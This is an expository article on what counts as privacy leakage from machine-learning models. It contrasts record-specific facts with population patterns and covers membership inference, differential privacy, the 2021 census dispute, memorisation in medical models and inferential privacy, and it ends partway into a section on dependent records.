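# What counts as privacy leakage in machine learning: facts about training records and facts about populations

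## What can a trained model reveal, and about whom?

Privacy leakage in machine learning is the disclosure of information about people through a model trained on personal data. A model is a computer program fitted to examples, such as a bank's past loans or a hospital's past patients, instead of having its rules written by hand. Its answers must carry some information about those examples to be useful, so people who use the model can learn something about the examples even if the records are kept private. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call this indirect leakage. Access control and encryption can stop outsiders from reading the records, but not from learning about them through the finished model.

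Researchers mostly study this leakage by attacking models. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the model's parameters.

### A hospital, Ana and Ben

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients. Each record holds a patient's age, home district, symptoms and diagnosis. The model uses the age, district and symptoms to estimate how likely a patient is to have tuberculosis. Ana is one of the 1,000. Ben lives in the same city and could easily have been a patient at the hospital, but he never was, and it has no data on him. An attacker who can query the model wants to know whether each of them has tuberculosis.

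The 1,000 records are the training set, S. The theory treats them as random draws from a data distribution, D, which here covers all the patients this hospital might have seen, weighted by how common each kind of patient is. Ana's record is in S and Ben's is not, though his could also have been drawn from D. The learner, A, is the procedure that turns a training set into a model, so A(S) is the hospital's model. This set-up follows *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which also assumes that the draws are independent of one another. Real patients are not independent draws (families fall ill together, and the same person comes back), so D is an idealisation, but most formal definitions of the attacks below still rely on it.

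An attacker might learn facts about one record, such as that Ana is in S or that her record says tuberculosis. Such information is record-specific when it depends on which records were in the training set and nobody could learn it from the distribution alone.

A trained model can also reveal facts about the sample as a whole, for example that 112 of the 1,000 patients had tuberculosis, a number that no single patient's record contains.

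Facts about the population hold for everyone in D, whether or not their records are in the training data. People with a lasting cough and weight loss have tuberculosis more often than people without these symptoms, and the hospital would have found the same pattern in any other large sample of its patients. Finding this population-level information is the reason for training the model.

Facts about a sample are hard to separate from facts about the population it came from. If 10% of the patients in D have tuberculosis, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain between 80 and 120 cases. An attacker who learns that S contains roughly 100 cases has therefore learned mostly about D, and only the exact count, 112, is specific to S.

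### Four kinds of attack

Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker already has Ana's record and wants to know whether the hospital used it, which is a fact about one record. The attack does the most harm when the training records share a sensitive trait. If the hospital had trained only on tuberculosis patients, membership would reveal Ana's diagnosis. The attack works because models are often more accurate and more confident on records from their training set than on new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) reached over 70% accuracy on Texas hospital discharge records, compared with 50% for random guessing. The same idea had earlier been applied to published statistics. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, who call it tracing in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private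 Data*, recount how geneticists in 2008 used published gene frequencies to work out whether a given person's DNA was in a study. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then changed their rules for access to such statistics.

In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model and the known values in a person's record to guess a hidden one. If the hidden value is Ana's diagnosis, the attacker can query the hospital's model for it. If it is her home district, the attacker can try each district in turn and keep the one for which the model's output best fits what is already known about her. The target is a fact about one record, though the attacker may infer it from a population pattern. Many authors call this attack "model inversion", a term that Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, apply to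 anything from recovering a typical input for a class to inferring unknown attributes of known individuals. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, distinguish the terms by the target, using "attribute inference" for someone from S, like Ana, and "model inversion" for someone from D, like Ben.

Distribution inference, also called property inference, is learning a statistical property of the training data as a whole rather than a fact about any one person in it. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) gives the proportion of males and the mean age as examples. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, propose a stricter definition, in which the attacker tries to learn a property of the distribution that produced the training data. Their examples include a loan-scoring model that reveals what share of the lender's past customers belonged to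 a particular race.

Reconstruction means recovering training records, or close copies of them, from the model. The attacker need not start with anyone's record. Levi and Dagan mention names, phone numbers and email addresses that researchers have extracted word for word from language models. These are facts about individual records. A successful reconstruction also reveals membership, because extracting Ana's record from the model shows that it was in S. In the older literature on published statistics, "reconstruction" has a slightly different meaning. Dwork and colleagues define it as an attack by someone who knows the ordinary details in each row of the database, though not necessarily whose they are, and recovers one secret yes-or-no value, such as sickle cell status, for nearly every row.

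### One correct guess, two causes

Suppose the attacker enters Ana's age, her district, a lasting cough and weight loss. The model returns a 70% chance of tuberculosis, and the attacker correctly concludes that she has it. The correct guess doesn't show where the information came from. A lasting cough and weight loss point towards tuberculosis in anybody, but the model might also have stored something from Ana's own record.

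Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) give a clinical example of the same contrast in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. Doctors want a model to infer tuberculosis when a 36-year-old has weight loss and a cough. If a 36-year-old has only high blood pressure and knee pain, they don't want the model to infer tuberculosis merely because that patient's diagnosis was in the training data.

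We can tell the two causes apart by training the model again without Ana's entry and asking the same question. The invented figures below show what each cause would look like. Ana is 36 and Ben is 41, and they live in different districts, so the model can distinguish their entries.

| What the attacker enters | Chance of tuberculosis, model trained with Ana's record | Chance of tuberculosis, model trained without it |
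|---|---|---|
| Ana, with cough and weight loss | 70% | 69% |
| Ben, with cough and weight loss | 69% | 69% |
| Ana, with high blood pressure and knee pain | 80% | 2% |
| Ben, with high blood pressure and knee pain | 2% | 2% |

The model would have predicted tuberculosis from Ana's cough and weight loss even without her record, and it reveals just as much about Ben, whom the hospital has never seen. But when the symptoms are high blood pressure and a painful knee, the prediction about Ana depends almost entirely on her own record, so it doesn't expose Ben. Someone who already knew the medical pattern could have made the cough-based guess without the model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, use the statistical term "imputation" for guessing a hidden value this way, from general correlations and without access to the model.

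Users of most large models trained on health records can enter prompts and read the outputs but cannot retrain the model, so Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests around prompts. They worked with EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes, and trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. They gave the model the start of a real patient's history, removed every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and sampled many continuations. If the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them, they examined the case further. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient whose history included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Low counts are common in people with HIV, so they attributed the prediction to sound medical inference. In another, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations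 for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little more than a history of falls and a short visit to the emergency department. They found no relevant cue in the prompt and marked the case for further checks. The falls may have been a cue, however, since heavy drinkers fall more often than other people.

A further check was to change the details that identify the person and leave the rest alone. If the prediction disappears, the authors infer that the model had stored an individual. Age is the only demographic detail EHRMamba2 uses, so they changed that. For two patients whose diagnoses the model had guessed correctly, one with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse, the predictions held steady across nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. In the alcohol case they dropped at older ages, but drinking varies with age across the whole population, so this drop is weak evidence of a stored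 record. Retraining the model without the patient, preferably several times because training involves chance, would give better evidence.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes a guarantee out of this comparison between training with a person and training without. A learner A satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for every set Y of possible models,

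Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y]

The probabilities come from randomness that the learner deliberately adds during training. Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε. Because S and S′ can be swapped, the probability can also fall by at most the same factor. Some versions, including the one in Yeom and colleagues, replace a record instead of adding or removing one. The definition does not depend on D and must hold for every pair of neighbouring training sets, however unusual.

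At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, and the model carries no information about the data. At ε = 0.1 the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105. If the hospital would have a 20% chance of getting a model that rates Ana more likely than not to have tuberculosis without her record, then with her record the chance is between 18.1% and 22.1%. Someone who sees the model can therefore infer very little about whether Ana was in the data. Yeom and colleagues proved a corresponding limit for membership inference on average. The share of members whom an attacker correctly flags can exceed the share of people drawn from D whom the attacker wrongly flags by at most e^ε − 1, or about 10.5 percentage points here.

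In practice, organisations often choose a much larger ε because the added randomness reduces accuracy. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. In the formula above, that allows a factor of more than 300 million, so on paper it guarantees almost no privacy. However, the mathematical analysis is often worst-case and loose. Because the actual privacy is hard to estimate, NIST recommends testing with real attacks as well.

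Even with a small ε, a model can learn the link between coughing and tuberculosis, because the link doesn't depend on any single patient. The guarantee also does nothing for Ben, whose record is in neither training set. The model can also reveal facts about the sample as a whole. Dwork and colleagues explain that when two training sets differ in k records, the permitted factor grows to e^(kε). Turning a sample with 100 tuberculosis cases into one with 200 means changing 100 records, which at ε = 0.1 allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An attacker may be able to tell those two samples apart easily.

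Researchers agree that a model leaks information about a person when its answer about them depends on their own training record, but they disagree about whether it leaks when it would have given the same answer without that record. Dwork and colleagues call inference from population patterns "the attack that isn't". Jayaraman and Evans, following the computer scientist Graham Cormode, count such inference as a privacy risk if the model makes a guess about someone more accurate, whether or not that person's record was in the training set.

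## Why do many privacy researchers say that inference from population patterns is not leakage?

Privacy researchers began with a much stricter standard than the narrow view. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. The hospital's model leaks information about Ben by that standard, because an attacker who knows about his cough can use the model to make a better guess about his health. Many researchers have since given up Dalenius's goal because nobody can achieve it with useful data, and achieving it would mean suppressing the findings that people collect data for.

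### Why nobody can meet Dalenius's goal

Dwork and Naor (2010) illustrate the problem with an example in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little about her height until the attacker looks up the Lithuanian average. If the average is 5 feet 6 inches, she is 5 feet 4 inches. The attacker learns this even if the database has no record of Terry Gross.

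The general proof constructs similar side information for almost any useful release and almost any secret.

1. A useful release answers questions whose answers people could not reliably guess beforehand. Call the answers w. In the story, w is the Lithuanian average.
2. Somebody who knows the database picks a secret from it, y, written as a string of ℓ zeros and ones. From w they compute another string of the same length, r, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know w.
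3. They compare y and r digit by digit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. If y is 1011 and r is 0110, the result is 1101. They give the attacker this result, together with the recipe for computing r from w.
4. The attacker reads w in the release, computes r, and compares it with 1101 in the same way. This gives back the secret, 1011.

Cryptographers call r a one-time pad. Without the release, 1101 is useless, because every four-digit secret fits it equally well. An attacker with both pieces succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the required length. An attacker with only the side information succeeds with probability at most μ + η + 2^(−ℓ), where μ is the best chance of finding a secret from the release alone and η measures how far r falls short of perfect randomness. For a secret of ℓ = 20 digits, 2^(−ℓ)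 is about one in a million. So if the release is safe on its own, adding the side information raises the chance of disclosure from tiny to nearly certain.

Adding noise to the answers doesn't make the goal achievable. As long as the noisy answers stay close to the true ones, the attacker can recover the same r with an error-correcting code, a method for restoring a slightly garbled message. The proof applies to every release except a useless one, such as a blank page or a list of random numbers.

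Dwork and Naor themselves call this attacker "arguably contrived", since somebody who already knows the secret has to prepare the hint. The proof therefore doesn't show how often real statistics expose people in this way. It does show that nobody can promise they never will without also limiting what attackers know. Cryptographers can make a very similar promise for encrypted messages because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not, whereas the intended reader of a public database can also be the attacker.

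### Smoking and cancer

The smoking example suggests that Dalenius's impossible goal is not worth even approximating. Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013), in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, point out that the goal would forbid learning that smoking is linked to cancer, because anyone who knows that a person smokes could then infer that the person has a higher risk of cancer. They also find it odd to call something a violation of a person's privacy when it happens whether or not that person takes part in the study.

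Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, most of them at the US Census Bureau, argue in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) that an unwanted inference about someone is a privacy breach only if it happened because the data included that person's own information. Their example is a large American study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972. An insurer can use its results to charge a heavy smoker more, even one born after that year. That smoker would surely prefer that the insurer did not know about the risk, but the study cannot have used the data of someone who was not yet born.

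We can settle the matter from the dates alone only for people born too late to take part in the study. For a volunteer, we have to ask, as with Ana, what the insurer would have inferred if the volunteer's own file had been missing.

This is a different comparison from Dalenius's. Write K for what the attacker knows beforehand. His goal requires

Pr[secret | K, release] ≈ Pr[secret | K]

so it compares the attacker's beliefs before and after the release. Kifer and colleagues object that this treats anything anyone learns from data as a violation. They compare two beliefs that the attacker might hold after a release:

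Pr[secret | K, release made with the person's record] ≈ Pr[secret | K, release made without it]

Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, keeps these two beliefs close when ε is small, whatever K is. To show why that matters, Kifer and colleagues imagine a 52-year-old woman named Jessie and a release that gives the exact number of 52-year-old women in a census. The count is 523 with Jessie's answer and 522 without it. An attacker who already knows about the other 522 women learns Jessie's age from the exact count, while an attacker who knows nothing about them learns very little. Experts disagree about which attacker to plan for. Differential privacy avoids the choice by adding random noise, so that the bureau is almost equally likely to publish 523 with or without Jessie's answer.

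The same comparison applies to the height story. Suppose Terry Gross were one of 10,000 women in the database. Because she is two inches shorter than average, removing her record would raise the average by about 0.0002 inches. The attacker would infer almost the same height with or without her record, so on this view her record did not cause the disclosure.

### Gertrude's insurance premium

*Differential Privacy*, a 2017 primer by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues for readers without a technical background, illustrates the two kinds of inference with an example about life insurance. Gertrude is 65, drinks coffee and has a policy worth $100,000. Her insurer thinks she has a 1% chance of dying in the next year, so it charges her 1% of the policy's value. She is deciding whether to join a medical study. Whether or not she joins, the study will find that coffee drinkers have more strokes, and the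 insurer will raise its estimate of her risk to 2%. If she joins, the study's tests will also show that she has a 50% chance of dying from a stroke within the year.

| What happens | Insurer's estimate that she will die within a year | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 1% | $1,000 |
| Gertrude stays out, and the insurer reads the results | 2% | $2,000 |
| Gertrude joins, and the researchers publish with ε = 0.01 | at most 2.02% | at most $2,020 |
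| Gertrude joins, and the researchers publish with ε = 1 | at most 5.26% | at most $5,260 |
| Gertrude joins, and the insurer sees her test results | 50% or more | more than $50,000 |

With ε = 0.01, joining can cost Gertrude at most $20 in the first year. The study itself costs her $1,000, and differential privacy does not prevent that loss. Nissim and colleagues argue that she cannot expect better protection than she would get by staying out, because she has no right to stop other people from volunteering. The finding may also help her, since she can drink less coffee.

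The inference can be much more precise than a change in risk. In another of their examples, a newspaper publishes the average salary in a school district for teachers with five years of experience. John has five years of experience and is about to start teaching there, so a friend who knows this can work out his salary. The average does not include John's data, so by the same reasoning the newspaper has not breached his privacy. Under the narrow definition, whether an inference counts as leakage therefore depends on its cause, not on how accurate or harmful it is.

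Shokri and colleagues applied this argument to machine learning. A useful model has to generalize, which means making accurate predictions for people outside its training set. Suppose that training uncovers a strong correlation between people's visible traits and their genetic risk of some disease. Anyone who knows the correlation can infer something about a stranger's genes from the stranger's visible traits, even if the model's maker never had any data on that person. Choosing different training records would not prevent this, and even if the maker kept the model secret, another team could find the same correlation in another sample. Shokri and colleagues therefore measured only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population, and chose membership inference as the basic test.

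### The 2021 census dispute

The two views conflicted over the US census. The Census Bureau had decided to protect the 2020 results with differential privacy. For 2010 it had used swapping, exchanging some households' records with those of similar households nearby. In April 2021 it released the 2010 figures with noise added by a trial version of the new system, and asked for comments. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested, among other things, whether the noise would stop somebody from predicting the race of individual voters.

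They used a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each race, it multiplies two numbers:

Pr[race | name, place] ∝ Pr[name | race] × Pr[race | place]

For each race, the method multiplies how common the voter's surname is among people of that race by that race's share of the residents of the voter's census block, the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes figures. It then scales the results so that the probabilities for all races add up to 1. For example, an invented surname might belong to 1 in 200 Hispanic people and 1 in 20,000 White people. In a block where 30% of the residents are Hispanic and the rest are White, a person with this name has about a 98% probability of being Hispanic. If only 2% of the residents are Hispanic, the probability is about 67%.

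Kenny and colleagues applied the method to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file gives each voter's self-reported race. They counted a prediction as wrong if the most probable race was not the one in the file.

| Names used in the prediction | Errors with the 2010 census figures | Errors with noise at ε = 12.2 | Errors with noise at ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
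| Last | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| First and last | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| First, middle and last | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

About 70% of the voters were White, so guessing "White" every time would have been wrong for about 30% of them. The predictions were far better than that, and the noise hardly affected them. Kenny and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall dramatically, because they thought the new system should prevent exactly this kind of analysis. They concluded that the system "fails to universally protect respondent privacy". They recommended that the bureau return to a method like swapping, partly for this reason and partly because the noise distorted the populations of voting districts.

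Within days, ten researchers, including Dwork, Naor and Nissim, replied to Kenny and colleagues in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that Kenny and colleagues had confused learning that smoking causes cancer with learning the medical details of the patients in a study. The prediction about a voter depends on the voter's name and address, and it changes when the voter moves to another neighbourhood. The researchers saw the unchanged error rates as a success, because differential privacy should leave population patterns intact.

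Bun and colleagues were right about what the test had measured. The error rates show that the noisy data still described the racial make-up of the blocks well enough to be useful. They do not show whether any voter's own census answer affected the prediction about that voter, which somebody could find out only by repeating the calculation without that answer. Bun and colleagues also wrote that the system allowed such predictions without compromising any respondent's privacy, but the test does not establish that. At ε = 12.2, the formal guarantee allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 200,000. Small blocks are a particular worry because one answer makes up a third of the total in a block of three people, while it barely changes the racial shares in a block of 300. Without enough noise, a prediction about someone in the smaller block would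 partly repeat that person's own answer.

In their reply, *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) agreed that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, and admitted that some of their earlier language had been too strong. They did not agree that differential privacy is the only definition that matters, because the public might care more about what statisticians call absolute disclosure risk, the probability that an intruder can work out a fact about someone from the published data and whatever the intruder already knew.

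To measure it, they predicted the same voters' race from names alone, and then from names together with census figures protected at ε = 19.61, the bureau's final setting. Adding the census figures cut the error rate from 40.9% to 15.5% when they used last names, and from 19.0% to 10.2% when they used first, middle and last names. The last-name figures exaggerate the effect, because an error rate of 40.9% is worse than guessing "White" for everybody. The full-name figures are better evidence that the census helps a stranger guess a voter's race. The effect also varied by race, with the census figures changing the probability of a voter's actual race by an average factor of 1.96 for White voters and 14.0 for Asian voters.

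Kenny and colleagues found support in a report that the Census Bureau commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The census is supposed to include everybody, so learning that someone is in it does them no harm. JASON concluded that the bureau should worry about whether the published data help people infer someone's characteristics. This is a good reason not to judge a census by membership inference, but a weaker objection to differential privacy, which also limits what anyone can learn from the content of Jessie's answer.

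Neither set of error rates contradicts the other side's argument, because the two sides make different comparisons. Kenny and colleagues compared predictions made with the census figures to predictions made without them, as Dalenius would have done. For Bun and colleagues, the relevant comparison is between figures published with one voter's answer and figures published without it. Outside very small blocks, the prediction about that voter would be almost the same either way. We can't use the error rates to decide which comparison should define privacy.

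### Patients who return to a model trained on their records

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* that a person's own record can have a large effect on a model's predictions. If such effects were always negligible, a definition of leakage that counts only them would be of little use. The team used four collections of patient data: two of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records. They split each patient's records by date, trained models only on the earlier ones, and tested whether a model made different predictions about a patient's later records if it had trained on that patient's earlier ones.

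For each collection, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of 100 models and absent from that of the other 100. Over so many models, the effects of which other patients were included average out, so a consistent difference between the two groups of models suggests that the patient's own earlier records caused it. When the team divided the 200 models into two groups at random, they found no significant differences for any record.

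With the real division, they found significant differences in all four collections. Most were small, but some predictions shifted by more than 70 percentage points. The effect became rarer and weaker with time. But in the largest collection, which had electrocardiograms from 1.8 million patients, it still appeared in some recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

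The emergency department results show that two models can find population patterns equally well even when one depends much less on individual records. Knolle and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a neural network. Both scored about 83.4% on new patients, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. But the random forest's predictions changed significantly for 1,469 of 65,402 later records (2.25%), while the neural network's changed significantly for 83 (0.12%). For the training records, the shares were 93.53% and 3.61%. The two models would have scored almost the same on a test of how well strangers can predict patients' outcomes.

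The possible harm in this experiment is a wrong diagnosis, and no attacker is involved. Suppose a patient's old electrocardiograms were all normal and the patient now has a heart attack. A model trained on the old recordings may rate a heart attack as less likely than it would have without them. In simulated use, models trained on a patient's data missed more of that patient's new conditions than models trained without it, but they did better when the patient's health had not changed. The team compared only later records whose predictions had already changed significantly, and had divided the data to include many new conditions. The results therefore show the direction of the error but not how often it would happen in a hospital, and the team describes the number of missed diagnoses as modest. An attacker might still exploit the effect, because membership inference attacks rely on the same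 kind of shift in a model's predictions.

Knolle and colleagues also trained smaller models on the electrocardiograms with differential privacy. When they protected single recordings, they still found significant changes in a substantial share of later records, even at ε = 1. Patients had contributed more than three recordings each on average, so hiding the influence of one recording still left the influence of the others. When they protected whole patients, by keeping only each patient's latest recording, they found at most two affected later records at any setting, even ε = 1,000. The formal guarantee is practically meaningless at that value, so it cannot alone explain the improvement. The models also became less accurate, partly because the team had discarded most of the recordings.

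For differential privacy to protect a person, the "one record" in its definition has to cover everything that person contributed. Even that may not be enough. Knolle and colleagues warn that a model trained without a patient's data may still have learned something about that patient from a sibling's data, because relatives can resemble each other medically.

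## Why do others say that such inference can still violate privacy?

Critics of the narrow definition focus on the person whose secret is revealed. If an insurer correctly guesses that Alice has HIV, it makes little difference to her whether the guess came from her own record or from the records of people like her. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue that anyone who accurately infers her HIV status from published answers has breached her privacy, even if her record is not in the data.

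### Cormode's attack

*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) showed how easily someone can make such guesses from data that satisfy differential privacy. It assumed a table in which each person's row holds several facts that a stranger could observe or look up, such as sex and education, and one sensitive fact, such as occupation. The table's owner answers only counting questions and adds random noise to each answer. The attack has three steps.

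1. For every pair of a sensitive value and an observable value, the attacker asks how many people have both. One question might be how many managers work more than 40 hours a week.
2. From the noisy counts, the attacker estimates Pr[s], the share of people with sensitive value s, and Pr[tᵢ | s], the share of those people who have observable value tᵢ.
3. For a target with observable values t₁ to tₘ, the attacker guesses the s that makes Pr[s] × Pr[t₁ | s] × … × Pr[tₘ | s] largest.

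Statisticians call this method naive Bayes because it assumes the observable facts are unrelated to one another among people with the same sensitive value. This assumption is rarely true, but the guesses are often good.

The noise only has to hide one person, so it is too small to stop the attack. Suppose 2,000 of 5,000 managers work more than 40 hours a week. If the noise adds 20 to the 2,000, the share rises from 40% to 40.4%. Nobody could tell from this whether a particular manager is in the table, but the pattern is almost unchanged.

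Cormode tried the attack on a census-style survey of 30,718 adults and a 1997 survey of 10,108 internet users. He also looked separately at the people for whom the method gave one answer a probability above 80%.

| Survey | Sensitive value | Accuracy of always guessing the most common value | People with a guess above 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Occupation (14 kinds) | 13% | a few hundred (about 1%) |
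| Adults | Marital status (7 kinds) | 45% | over 8,000 (about 25%) |
| Internet users | Household income (9 bands) | 18% | about 300 (3%) |
| Internet users | Occupation (5 kinds) | 23% | about 1,700 (17%) |

Among these people, up to 85% of the guesses were right. Accuracy fell only gradually as Cormode added noise, and even at ε = 0.01 the attack did better than a trivial guess. The attack took about three seconds on the larger survey.

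Cormode also compared differential privacy with an older method, which hides each person's sensitive value in a small group of people with different values. Many researchers had abandoned the older method after an attack that learned correlations across the groups and used them to match values to people. When Cormode repeated that attack with groups of seven, it guessed fewer than 30% of occupations correctly, making it less accurate than his own attack on the differentially private counts. If we judge a method by how accurately strangers can guess people's sensitive values, differential privacy is not always the safer choice.

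Cormode's attack was about as accurate on people he had left out of the counts as on people he had included, so it had learned a population pattern. He did not claim that differential privacy's guarantee had failed, but argued that an attacker who is confident of someone's secret doesn't care whether that person took part. The release also makes new attacks possible, because a blackmailer who could never pay for a large genetic study can build a classifier from its published statistics for free.

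A much simpler attack needs only two counts, the number of women in a postcode and the number of them who have HIV. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Inferential or Differential* (2012), 99 of the 100 women in Alice's postcode have HIV, so Alice almost certainly has it too, whether or not her record is in the data. They calculated that with noise at ε = 0.1 on each count, the expected ratio of the two noisy counts is still within 2% of the true one. That average overstates the attack's reliability, because by their own variance formula the ratio typically misses by about 20 percentage points for a group of 100 women and about 2 points for a group of 1,000. The noise therefore protects small groups, but strong patterns in large groups remain a danger.

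An early paper on differential privacy, quoted by Wang and colleagues, describes a person who hides "in a high mountaintop cave". Other people's data would still reveal things about the hermit, so the hermit cannot expect to control what it reveals. Defenders of the narrow view also reply, as they did about the census, that nobody can remove such inferences without removing the findings.

Han and Wang's experiments support this reply more than they intended. In three extracts of 500,000 US census records each, noise heavy enough to prevent accurate guesses also made the answers too inaccurate to be useful to honest analysts. They concluded that differential privacy cannot provide both privacy and useful data if inference counts as a violation. But any other method that kept the counts accurate would have the same problem, because analysts and attackers use the same counts.

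Wang and colleagues answer that even if the hermit has no control over the data, the publisher does. A publisher can sometimes give researchers what they need without helping attackers. For example, a table showing which diseases respond to a medicine may be very useful, and if several diseases respond, knowing that a patient improved doesn't reveal which one the patient has. This works only when the researcher and the attacker want different facts, but in Cormode's attack they both want to know how the sensitive value depends on the observable ones.

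### A contagious disease in one household

The smoking example doesn't fit data in which one person's record depends on another's. Suppose Ben was never a patient at the hospital, but the parents and sister he lives with were. The hospital publishes a noisy count (ε = 1) of tuberculosis cases among its patients at each address. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an infection reaches everyone in a household or no one, and that the attacker initially puts the chance that Ben's household is infected at 10%.

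The true count for Ben's address is then either 0 or 3. With Laplace noise, the usual kind, a published figure of 3 or more is about 20 (e³) times as likely if the true count is 3 as if it is 0. Seeing such a figure raises the attacker's odds that Ben is ill from 1:9 to about 20:9, a probability of 69%.

| Person | In the data? | Attacker's estimate before | Highest possible estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
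| A patient who lives alone | Yes | 10% | 23% |
| Ben, if infection reaches everyone or no one | No | 10% | 69% |
| Ben, if each member of an infected household has an 80% chance of catching it | No | 8% | 48% |

Ben is more exposed than a patient whose record is in the data. The attacker learns about him from his family's specific records. This is not a population pattern, since another sample of patients would probably not include his family. Yet comparing releases with and without Ben's record shows no leakage, because he has no record in the data.

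Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measure this kind of exposure by the change from the attacker's prior belief to the belief after the release. A release satisfies ν-inferential privacy (ν is the Greek letter nu) for a person if, for any two values a and b of that person's secret,

Pr[a | release] / Pr[b | release] ≤ e^ν · Pr[a] / Pr[b]

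For the patient who lives alone, ν and ε are both 1. The two are always equal when people's data are independent of one another. For Ben, ν is 3 in the simple case. For a person whose identical twin is also in the database, ν is 2ε, and in a database of n perfect clones it would be nε.

Most correlations are much weaker than this. For each person, Ghosh and Kleinberg add up how strongly everyone else's data can influence theirs. If the total is never more than 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ. With a total influence of one half, for example, the attacker's odds can change by a factor of at most e^(4ε). As the total approaches 1, this bound grows without limit, and in some networks a tiny increase in ε can make people much easier to expose. For the positive correlations that heredity and contagion usually produce, publishing a sum with Laplace noise, one of the most common methods, gives the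 worst case.

The measure alone doesn't show which changes in belief are objectionable. In a 2017 summary, Ghosh and Kleinberg accept that people do not usually regard the smoking inference as a violation, although that inference can make ν much larger than ε. They say only that protection from inference may be desirable in some cases.

The hospital cannot solve the problem by protecting Ben against every attacker, regardless of what the attacker believes. Kifer and Machanavajjhala explain why in *Pufferfish*, building on their 2011 "no free lunch" argument. An attacker might think that only two databases are possible: one that includes Bob and has no cancer patients, and one that leaves Bob out and has 10,000. This attacker could learn whether Bob is in the data from even a very rough count of cancer patients. To prevent that, the hospital would have to make its output nearly the same for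 both databases. Other attackers could pair up any two databases in this way, so the output would have to be nearly the same for every database, which would make it useless.

Any useful limit on what attackers can infer therefore depends on assumptions about what they believe. Pufferfish is a framework for stating those assumptions openly. An expert on the data chooses which statements are secrets, which pairs of secrets attackers must not be able to tell apart, and which distributions θ might have produced the data. For every chosen pair, s and s′, and every θ, the release must satisfy

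Pr[output | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output | s′, θ]

and the same with s and s′ exchanged. The expert can choose the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" while leaving people free to find out whether Bob is ill. To protect Ben, the expert would choose "Ben has tuberculosis" and "Ben does not", and include distributions in which families infect each other.

According to *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He, Kifer and colleagues, 2026), one reason organisations rarely use such definitions is that a program can satisfy them when run once but reveal the real data when run twice. Suppose a program outputs two complete databases, the real one and a decoy. It always puts the database in which the secret is true on the left and the one in which it is false on the right. It draws the decoy at random from the assumed distribution, so an attacker who shares that assumption can't tell which database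 is real and learns nothing about the secret, which counts as zero leakage by this standard. If the program runs again, though, it will probably draw a different decoy, and the attacker can then identify the real database because it appears both times.

Bai and colleagues call such examples pathological, but the definition allows them. They proved that for a Pufferfish guarantee to weaken no faster than in proportion to the number of releases, the releases must also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy. They therefore recommend using existing differentially private methods and choosing a smaller ε to allow for the correlations.

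### What differential privacy promises relatives

Some researchers have concluded from cases like Ben's that differential privacy relies on an unstated assumption that records are independent. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal argued this in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable: Differential Privacy Under Dependent Tuples*, using an attack on data from Gowalla, a social network where users shared their locations. They combined differentially private answers with information about a user's friends to infer the user's location.

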